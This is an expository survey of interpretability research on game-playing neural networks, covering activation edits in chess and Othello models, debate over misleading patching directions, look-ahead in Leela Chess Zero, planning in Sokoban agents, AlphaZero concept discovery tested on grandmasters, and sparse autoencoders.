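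Any change to the board that frees the queen also changes something else. Removing the rook changes the material balance, moving the king changes its safety, and placing a pawn on e4 closes the file. The researcher could instead edit the activations, setting the encoding of the queen's freedom to "yes" and leaving the encoding of the rook's attack alone, but the two encodings would then contradict each other. While the rook attacks along the file, a queen that left it would leave its king in check, which the rules forbid. No chess position has this combination of properties, so there is no correct response to compare the network's output with.

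A concept's encoding may overlap with those of other concepts, even when the concept could in principle change alone. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probes also became less certain about the positions of the other pawns. A change in play could come partly from these side effects. Running probes for related concepts before and after an edit, as he did, at least shows how far the edit's effects have spread.

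An edit can also create activations that the network never normally produces. McGrath and colleagues report that every activation after a residual block in AlphaZero lies between 0 and 15. An edit can push an activation outside this range, and even edits that stay within it can produce a combination of activations that never normally occurs. In Karvonen's model, skill edits that were too large also led to illegal moves and random characters.

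An edit can be informative even if it produces unfamiliar activations. Othello-GPT made very few errors on boards that legal play could never produce. The evidence is stronger when the edit causes a specific change that the researcher predicted in advance, because damage from the edit can easily make play worse in general but is unlikely to produce exactly the moves that would be legal if one disc had changed colour.

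### Dormant pathways

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect and still give a false account of how the network normally works. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input, x, to its output by way of three internal numbers:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The information passes through h₃. The number h₁ also varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. They call h₂ dormant because changing it would affect the output, but it is always zero.

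If the current input is 1 and the saved activations come from an input of 5, patching h₃ changes the internal numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Patching the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives the same output. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁ and by 0 in h₂, and the patching formula spreads this difference over both, adding 2 to each. The internal numbers become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The second patch works because it combines the variation in h₁ with the influence of h₂, although the network never uses that direction to carry the input.

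The researchers found what they consider a real case in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The task is to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives some milk to someone. The right last word is "Mary", and the model uses information about which name came first to find it. The researchers searched for a single direction that carried this information in an intermediate layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and for another in the residual stream, the main set of activations that every layer reads and adds to. They patched each direction, then removed the part of it that the next step of the computation discards and patched again.

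| What the patch changed | Fall in preference for the right name (%) | Answers switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole intermediate layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

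A fall of more than 100 per cent means that the model, on average, came to prefer the wrong name. The direction in the intermediate layer lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to be common because at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the intermediate layer have no effect on later steps, which gives a patch plenty of disconnected variation to use. They found them even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

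Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include inventors of the method used to search for these directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that such directions reflect how information is distributed in the network, and that the test for them also rejects good explanations. In the tiny network, applying the test to h₃ by removing its disconnected part reduces the output after patching from 5 to 1.8.

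That figure depends on whether the direction is rescaled after part of it is removed. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and the patching formula requires a direction of length one. If the shortened direction is rescaled to length one, patching it gives an output of 5 again, but the misleading direction then passes the test too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than h₃. Either way, the test fails to identify the right direction in the tiny network, which supports the reply's main point. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial in this example, because describing the same three numbers in rotated coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the natural one. They think the distinction is more meaningful in a real model, whose components do recognisably different jobs.

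The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4.2 per cent of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent in the probability of the right name would count as a 50 per cent fall in preference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one decision, so three components with effects of this size could together reverse it. Both groups find that a direction in the residual stream works far better, and both want more evidence than a successful patch. Wu and colleagues insist on testing a direction on examples that were not used to find it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream and checking how later components respond.

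By these standards, the Othello and chess edits are fairly safe from this objection. They changed the residual stream, and their directions came from probes trained to read the board, whereas the GPT-2 direction came from a search for whatever would change the answer. A researcher who searched AlphaZero for the direction that most increased queen captures would need the extra checks.

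## Does the network look ahead, or only recognise patterns?

When Stockfish sacrifices a knight, an inspector can print the line of play that justifies it. A network that makes the same move in a single forward pass outputs no such line. It may have computed that the opponent has to take the knight and that a rook then gives mate, or it may only have learned that knight sacrifices tend to work against a king behind a certain formation of pawns.

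Both networks play the same move here, but they would make mistakes in different positions. If a distant bishop guards the mating square, a network that relies on the pawn formation will probably sacrifice the knight anyway, while one that looks ahead might take the bishop into account. To predict the policy, an inspector has to infer from the activations which kind of network it is.

Look-ahead means computation inside the network that represents future moves and lets them affect the current one. McGrath and colleagues used probes to decode mate threats from AlphaZero, which suggested that it looks at least one move ahead. But a probe cannot show that this information affects which move the network chooses.

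### Future moves inside Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested for both parts of this definition in Leela Chess Zero, using the network without its search. Even without search, a slightly smaller Leela network had reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

This network is a 15-layer transformer whose design makes it convenient to inspect. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and the squares exchange information through 360 attention heads. Each head computes a 64×64 table of how much every square takes from every other. The network scores a move using only the final activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands, so the researchers guessed that it might store future moves on their squares too.

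To find positions that call for look-ahead, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning move. They kept those in which Leela gave a probability of at least 50 per cent to each of the player's moves in the solution and a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10 per cent. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

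Their first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, they changed one piece so that the winning move was no longer best for Leela, while the small network's output hardly changed. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time, and measured the fall in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50 per cent down to 13. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the changed square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55, which would take 50 per cent down to 37. In the example, the activations at h4, which is still empty, help determine whether the network moves a knight to g6.

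The second line of evidence is that one attention head, number 12 in layer 12, often moves information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting the entry for this connection in the head's attention table to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

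Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose tables resemble the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move was a rook move to h4, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except back to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook move but had trouble using its consequences. In puzzles with longer solutions, the edit lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases, while the same edit to the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is probably the best evidence against simple pattern recognition, because the edit targets what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

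Third, they trained a probe to find the square, y, where the third move lands:

score(y) = (U·h_y) · (V·h_t) + c

Here h_y and h_t are the activations at square y and at the square where the first move lands, U and V are learned tables of weights, and c is a constant. The probe compares two squares the way an attention head does. After layer 12 it chose the right square in 92 per cent of test puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for probes on an untrained network, so most of its accuracy depends on what the network learned in training. But the comparison does not show why the trained network marks h4, which might be because h4 belongs to a familiar attacking pattern.

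The choice of puzzles also limits the findings. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Only 47 per cent of the original puzzles have this feature. The effects were weaker in the other 17 per cent, where the single attention entry mattered less than the head's other entries combined. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

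### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz sorted the puzzles by which of their moves land on the same square and extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the square of the fifth move affected which first move the network chose. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Probes could also decode the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect.

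The head that Jenner and colleagues identified also carries information back from the fifth move. It responds most when two successive moves land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, which can happen in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, patching any single head had little effect. Jenner and colleagues' head matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more when it does not.

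Cruz then tested whether the network considers more than one line, a question the earlier study had not tested. He collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela rated about equally. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other.

He concludes that his results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. For Leela the distinction may be partly a matter of degree. A head that responds to "capture on this square, then a move elsewhere" is recognising a pattern, but the pattern is made up of moves that nobody has played yet. This meets the definition of look-ahead given above but falls well short of a search procedure. Neither study explains how Leela finds a candidate third move or evaluates the position that follows it.

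### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have a fuller account of agents that play Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around walls onto marked targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move, such as pushing one into a corner, can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies have three layers, which run three times for every move, and they keep some activations from one move to the next. They learned from rewards and had no simulator of the game in which to try out moves.

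In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". The probes read only the 32 activations at that square in one layer, and they did far better than probes on the raw board.

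The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from the boxes to the targets, so an inspector can see something like a principal variation before the agent carries it out. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps, giving it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded routes predicted its later actions more accurately. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less systematic, consisting mainly of examples in which the arrows first follow an obvious but blocked route and then switch to a longer one that works.

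To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the choice was between routes for the agent, and in the other half between routes for a box. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. The team then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations along the short route, and an arrow towards the long route at its start. This table gives the percentage of levels that the agent solved by the long route:

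| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe directions | Agent's route, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random directions of similar size also worked about 30 per cent of the time in most cases, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the short route. The probe's directions still did much better at every layer. The agent appears to follow the plan the probes decode, at least when the plan concerns its own route.

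Taufeeque and colleagues went further and described how a similar network builds its plans. In a "box right" channel, one of the 59 that record routes, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. From the network's weights, they worked out the following process:

1. The first filters detect boxes, targets and the agent, and activate the route channels beside them.
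2. Other filters copy an activation from one square to the next in the channel's direction. Routes therefore grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker filters let a route turn.
3. Obstacles put negative values into the route channels. The same filters carry these values back along the route, which fades and leaves room for an alternative.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

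The team checked parts of this account by editing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent normally settles on one within a couple of steps. After the researchers cut the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels, both routes stayed active. They also multiplied by 1.4 the weights of the filters that extend routes, and an agent trained on 10×10 boards then solved a 40×40 level. Four other networks, trained from different random starts, contained the same main elements.

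The account also explains why the agent prefers short routes. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward with each step, so it has a reason to prefer them, but the activations in the route channels do not encode a route's length. Short routes tend to be chosen because they connect a box to a target sooner and then suppress the alternatives. A probe for route length in these channels could therefore fail even though the agent reliably takes the shorter route.

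Taufeeque and colleagues call their description partial, and they could not label 21 of the 96 channels. The description still covers the network's plans and the weights that build, drop and select between them. The work on Leela, by comparison, has located information about future moves and a few of the connections that carry it. Sokoban is also an easier case than chess, because each push changes only neighbouring squares and no opponent replies.

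### Reading a move from every layer

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek found thousands of such cases in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied (*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2026 version).

The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to the activations of an earlier layer. Leela's policy head doesn't work directly on those activations, because every layer also rescales what it passes on. So the researchers kept the rescaling in the later layers but set those layers' contributions to zero. For each layer, this gives the move probabilities the network would output if the remaining layers added nothing.

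The network never acts on these intermediate probabilities during play, so they could be meaningless. To check, the researchers took the policy from each of the layers, numbered 0 to 14, and entered it in a tournament as a separate player.

| Policy read from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
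| Full network | 2,268 |

The intermediate policies do play chess, and they improve with depth. But the network's preferred move changes between layers, rather than being settled early and then gaining confidence. In one puzzle, the preferred move went from a queen move to a greedy capture and then, at layer 6, to the winning knight sacrifice. A queen check ranked above the sacrifice at layers 9 and 10, and a rook move did at layer 12, but the sacrifice ranked first at the end. On average, a middle layer's ranking of the legal moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking.

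A forgotten puzzle, in the sense of Sandmann and colleagues, is one where the right move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not in the output. In one example, Black wins by giving up a rook with a capture on g4:

| Black's move | Layer 4 (%) | Layer 10 (%) | Layer 12 (%) | Layer 13 (%) | Output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g4 (wins) | 71.7 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 61.0 | 12.1 |
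| Rook to f1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 16.9 | 40.4 |
| Rook to h1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 23.0 |

The network's value head gives Black a 97.9 per cent chance of winning after the capture, and a 0.8 per cent chance after the rook move to f1, which the network prefers.

To see how common this is, the researchers filtered the Lichess puzzles much as the earlier study had and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the forgotten puzzles, although with so many layers the right move could have ranked first in some of them by chance. The researchers accepted a puzzle only if the network, after the right first move, gave a probability of more than 50 per cent to each of the player's later moves in the solution. And in 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step. Only the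 final step of the last layer, which processes each square separately, displaced it.

Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice and 76.9 per cent start with a check. In 68.3 per cent of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two, which a small amount of reliable look-ahead should be enough to find.

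### Does look-ahead fail in these puzzles?

The simplest explanation would be that the network fails to look ahead in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the three Leela experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Although the network chooses another move, it still gives the right one some probability, which an edit can lower.

Patching the squares of future moves again had unusually large effects in the middle and later layers. Zeroing the single attention entry in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of puzzles, it had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles.

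The researchers conclude that look-ahead operates normally on the forgotten puzzles. It might be safer to call it mostly intact, since the probes were less accurate on these puzzles and the edits had smaller effects. But both differences have other possible explanations. Probes on untrained networks were also less accurate on these puzzles, and the right move starts with a lower probability, so the edits can't reduce it as much.

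A further test linked look-ahead to the intermediate solutions. The researchers selected forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the one attention entry displaced the right move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In the rest, other connections or simpler rules of thumb must have been enough to keep it there.

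### A late preference for safe moves

The quiet replacement moves suggested that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much the moves favoured at each layer would change a given concept:

preference at layer l = Σ p_l(m) × (c after move m − c before it)

Here p_l(m) is the probability of move m at layer l, and c is one of the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, such as king safety. Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 0.3 and a retreat raises it by 0.2. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80 per cent and the retreat 20 per cent has a preference of 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.2 = −0.20. If the output reverses the two probabilities, the output's preference is +0.10.

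This method describes the moves a layer favours, using a standard from outside the network. It avoids the usual problems with probes because it does not look for an encoding of king safety. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers put more weight on the player's own king safety and on reducing the opponent's threats.

The drift might accompany the loss of the right moves without causing it, so the researchers tried to reverse the drift by steering. For each concept, they found the direction in a layer's activations that would most increase the full network's preference for that concept, averaged over positions from general play. They then pushed the activations along this direction or against it. They chose the strength of the push on half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this over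 200 random splits.

The best result came from an edit at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, well above what random directions achieved. At the strength that worked best on the whole set, the network solved 519 more puzzles but lost 129 it had solved before. The same edit recovered 71.7 per cent (about 6,200) of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the edit.

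This is good evidence that a late preference for safety helps to displace the right moves. But the edited network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit does more than restore solutions that the network had found and lost. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices or other forcing moves, so a general push towards aggressive play will find some of them whether or not look-ahead had already found them. For the same reason, the higher solve rate does not show that the edited network would play better in ordinary games.

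The results also don't identify the concept that the network uses. Stockfish's terms are only proxies for whatever the network encodes, and the calculation evaluates the position only one move ahead. Steering with several other terms also improved the solve rate, though less consistently. Sandmann and colleagues do not explain how the weights produce the preference for safety. They found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one.

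### Used without being decisive

The network might also forget these solutions because it was trained on wrong targets. Leela learns to predict the visit counts of a search, which can favour the wrong move. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1 per cent of the visits went to the right move, which was the most visited in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. In 77.5 per cent of cases, the probabilities at layer 13 were closer to this target, by the measure used in training, than the final output was.

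The network therefore generalises poorly to positions like these, which are rare and which it had probably never trained on. A preference for safe moves is sensible in most games, but it does harm when the winning move is a sacrifice. The last layer as a whole still adds about 600 Elo to the network's strength.

In these puzzles, look-ahead affects the network's output but does not determine its top move. Cutting the attention entry lowers the probability of the right move, even though the network ranks a different move first. In some puzzles, the same entry determines which move ranks first at layer 13, before the final layer changes the result.

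An inspector who had found the look-ahead circuit might wrongly predict that the network will play a mate in two. Another who saw only the quiet move might wrongly conclude that the network cannot find the mate, even though layer 13 ranked it first. The first mistake could not happen with a plain alpha-beta program, which always plays the move that its search scores highest. A network has no such rule, so the inspector has to follow the computation all the way to the output.

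Adding Leela's search repairs most of the damage, at a price. The search adds a bonus to each move's average value:

bonus = c · P · √N / (1 + n)

P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to it so far, N is the number of visits to all moves, and c sets the size of the bonus. In the example above, the winning capture's probability is 61 per cent at layer 13 but 12 per cent in the output, so the final layer cuts its bonus to a fifth, and the search takes longer to establish how good the capture is. With enough visits, the engine still solves forgotten puzzles, but it needs more visits than when it uses layer 13's probabilities. On puzzles that the network already solves, the final layer's probabilities make the search more efficient.

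## Can an inspection find concepts that nobody has named?

The inspections described so far mostly start from concepts that somebody has already defined, and a probe can find only what its designer has labelled. If AlphaZero's strength depends partly on ideas that no player has put into words, more probes of this kind will not reveal them.

The alternative is to let an algorithm propose patterns in the activations and to work out afterwards what they mean. But a layer with 16,384 activations contains infinitely many directions, and nearly all of them mean nothing to anyone. The algorithm needs a criterion other than human labels for choosing which directions to propose.

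### Factoring AlphaZero's activations

In an analysis they call preliminary, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which looks for a small set of patterns that add up to roughly the activations the network produces. For a network that computes a grid, the method can work square by square:

activations at a square ≈ a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + …

Each factor, F, is a fixed list with one number per channel, and the amounts, a, differ from square to square. With three channels and the two factors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a square with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the first factor and one of the second. Neither the amounts nor the numbers in a factor may be negative, so one factor can't cancel out another, and the factors tend to look like separate parts of a whole. A researcher can colour each square by its amount of one factor and see whether the map makes sense.

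Some of the factors relate to choosing moves. This fits the probe results, which suggested that AlphaZero's later layers choose a move. McGrath and colleagues count the readable factors as further evidence that the network encodes concepts people can understand.

The method doesn't need concepts to be labelled in advance, but a researcher still has to recognise what each factor's map shows. A factor that marks the squares where pieces might move is easy to recognise. A factor for an idea unknown to chess players would probably look like noise, and the researcher would overlook it. The method is therefore better at finding familiar concepts in unexpected places than at finding new ones.

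### Contrasting good lines with worse ones

Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts by focusing on those AlphaZero learns late. They took two versions of AlphaZero that differ by 75 Elo and searched its games for positions where the two networks prefer different moves. Because the gap is small, the difference is unlikely to be anything a beginner's book covers.

For each position, they ran AlphaZero's search. The search tree contains the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rates lower or visits less. Schut and colleagues assume that a plan has a reason, and that the reason is a direction, v, along which the activations extend further in the preferred line than in the worse one. They look for it by solving this problem:

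minimise Σ |v_i|, subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ at every step t

Here z_t⁺ is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z_t⁻ is the activations after t moves of the worse line. As with the sparse probes, the researchers try to keep irrelevant information out of a concept by driving most entries of v to zero. As printed, the condition would also accept an all-zero v, so a working version needs a minimum gap between the two sides.

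In a small example, the minimum gap is 1 and there are three activations. After one move, the activations are (5, 2, 1) in the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) in the worse one. After two moves, they are (6, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 1). The differences are (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 1). The solver returns v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a gap of exactly 1 at both steps. The second activation gets zero weight because it is higher in the preferred line after one move but lower after two. The third also gets zero weight because the first is enough to reach the minimum gap.

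The full procedure compares the preferred line with several worse ones, which branch off at different moves. It can reverse the inequality for plans that prevent something. It skips pairs of lines that score about equally in the search, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. If a concept matters only to the side carrying out the plan, the procedure checks every second step.

Finding such a direction proves very little by itself. One position supplies a modest number of inequalities, and v has up to 16,384 adjustable entries, so a solution will almost always exist. The direction might also represent only how well the game is going for the player. Preferred lines lead to better positions by AlphaZero's own estimate, so such a direction could pass the test nearly everywhere without containing any particular idea. The results therefore depend heavily on how the researchers filter the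 candidates.

### Is the concept teachable, and is it new?

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues fed 17,184 positions into AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions that the activations spanned. In the last layer of the network's main body, the activations spanned 8,269 directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from grandmaster games. The difference was smaller in a layer of the policy head, at 6,771 against 6,544. The raw input showed no such advantage for AlphaZero's games (728 against 730), so the extra variety arises inside the network. The researchers treated these counts as a rough proxy for the number of concepts and searched the main-body and policy-head layers.

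Their first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. For each direction, they collected prototypes, other positions where the same v separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. As the student, they chose the latest training checkpoint of AlphaZero that picked the same top move as the finished network in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

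The students learned much more from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set, a student played the remaining prototypes as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play. The comparison with random positions also addresses the worry about "going well for me". The prototypes of such a direction would be more or less random positions, so students should learn no more from them than from a random selection.

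However, students trained on prototypes did better than students trained on random positions even when tested on random positions. The prototypes seem to be useful training examples in general, so part of the improvement isn't specific to the concept. The student also never receives v, only the positions selected using v. None of these steps changes v inside AlphaZero, so they don't show that AlphaZero's policy uses v.

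The second filter is for novelty. The researchers extracted the main directions in the activations for human games, did the same for AlphaZero's games, and tried to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set:

novelty = error with k human-game directions − error with k AlphaZero-game directions

They kept a concept only if this number was positive for every k they tried. The first filter had removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and this one removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 or 18 of every thousand candidates passed both.

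Both sets of directions come from AlphaZero's network, so the novelty score compares two collections of games and does not measure what people know. A direction could pass as new even if grandmasters understand the idea well, because they may rarely get the kind of position in which AlphaZero applies it. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty is partly subjective, since any complex idea will resemble older ones, such as a sacrifice for long-term compensation. They chose a numerical score to avoid arguing case by case.

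### Teaching four grandmasters

The final test was on four of the world's best human players, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title. Each player first solved puzzles drawn from the prototypes of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

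| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Together | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right for 7 out of 16.)

All four players improved. By concept, scores rose for eight, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Even if the 11 extra solutions were spread as evenly as those counts allow, it would be about 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors. That is still reasonable evidence of improvement. A cruder test that uses only the direction of each change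 gives weaker evidence, since a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

The bigger weakness is that the study describes no control group for the grandmasters, although it compared the student network with a copy trained on random positions. Without a control group, we can't tell how much the grandmasters would have gained from studying a dozen of AlphaZero's games chosen by any other method. They may have learned that the answer to these puzzles tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move and started to look for one. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think players this strong are less prone to it than others because they search for unobvious moves all the time. That may be true, but the players solved only a quarter of the puzzles at the first attempt, so a general hint could have helped them. Schut and colleagues call the study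 a proof of concept, which seems about right.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four players as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already analysed AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one participant already knew its style. The published results are anonymous, so nobody outside the team can tell which row is Kramnik's.

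According to the same post, the grandmasters probably weren't missing any concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moves a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The resulting position differs from the grandmaster's only in that pawn. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. This works because the pawn on h6 has weakened the black king, and it would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

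Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is a standard idea. The post argues that strong players often know and spot the idea but reject the move because they overlook something several moves later or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. AlphaZero calculates better, which alone could explain why it found the move and the grandmaster did not.

This would explain the low scores before the lesson better than the improvement after it, because reading a dozen solutions doesn't improve anyone's calculation much. The lesson might still have changed which lines the players bothered to calculate. Someone who has just watched AlphaZero give up its queen for two smaller pieces may follow such a line to the end instead of dropping it. Whether that player has learned a new concept or only dropped a prejudice is partly a matter of taste. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar,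 that people have fixed ideas about which concepts apply in a given position, while AlphaZero combines concepts more freely.

Studying AlphaZero's lines in selected positions probably helped elite players predict its moves in related positions. The gain is only weak evidence that they learned 13 separate ideas, each corresponding to one direction in the network.

### Sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues' method needs a search tree and solves a separate problem for every concept. A sparse autoencoder processes activations in bulk and proposes thousands of candidates at once. It is a small network that learns a list of directions, called features, and rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few of them. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard version:

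f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d f + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ f_i

Here x is the network's activations, and f lists how active each feature is. The columns of W_d are the features' directions, each of length one, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The autoencoder also learns the parameters W_e, b and c. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets their relative weight.

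For example, an autoencoder for a network with only two activations might have three features: (1, 0) for "knight on f3", (0, 1) for "bishop on g2" and (0.6, 0.8) for "both at once". If the activations are (3, 4) and b is zero, the autoencoder can reconstruct them perfectly using either the first two features in amounts 3 and 4 or the third in amount 5. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the combined feature.

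But if the knight and bishop in this example usually appear together, the autoencoder has a reason to learn the pair as a single feature, even if the network encodes and uses the two pieces separately. Sparsity is a guess about how networks organise information. It may often be a good guess, but the loss doesn't measure how later layers use the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried replacing the sum of the f_i with the sum of f_i^p, where p falls from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, this sum approaches the number of active features. At p = 0.2, the penalty in the example is 2.57 for the two separate features and 1.38 for the combined one, before multiplying by λ, so it favors a single feature more strongly. With this change, the standard design performed as well as the gated autoencoder, which takes more compute and calculates separately whether to use a feature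 and how much of it to use.

### How to mark an autoencoder's work

Nobody knows the right list of features for an ordinary language model. For models trained on board games, part of the list is known, so Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on the chess model that Karvonen had built earlier. Probes had already shown that both models encode the board. For chess, the known part contains 768 facts of the form "there is a white knight on f3" (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares), plus strategic properties such as pins.

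They devised two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. To calculate coverage, they found the feature that best detects each fact on the list and averaged the results. For board reconstruction, they collected the features that are right about some fact at least 95 per cent of the time when active, then checked how much of the board those features together recover in new games.

The difference matters for narrow features. Say a feature is active in 40 positions, and a white knight stands on f3 in 38 of them. Its precision is 0.95. But if the knight is on f3 in 100 positions altogether, the feature misses 62 of them, and its recall is only 0.38. Coverage uses the F1 score, which combines the two numbers:

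F1 = 2 × 0.95 × 0.38 / (0.95 + 0.38) ≈ 0.54

The feature is a mediocre knight detector by this standard. It still works well for board reconstruction, because several such features can together cover the knight's different circumstances. Coverage matters if an inspector wants one feature per concept, but reconstruction is enough for reading the board.

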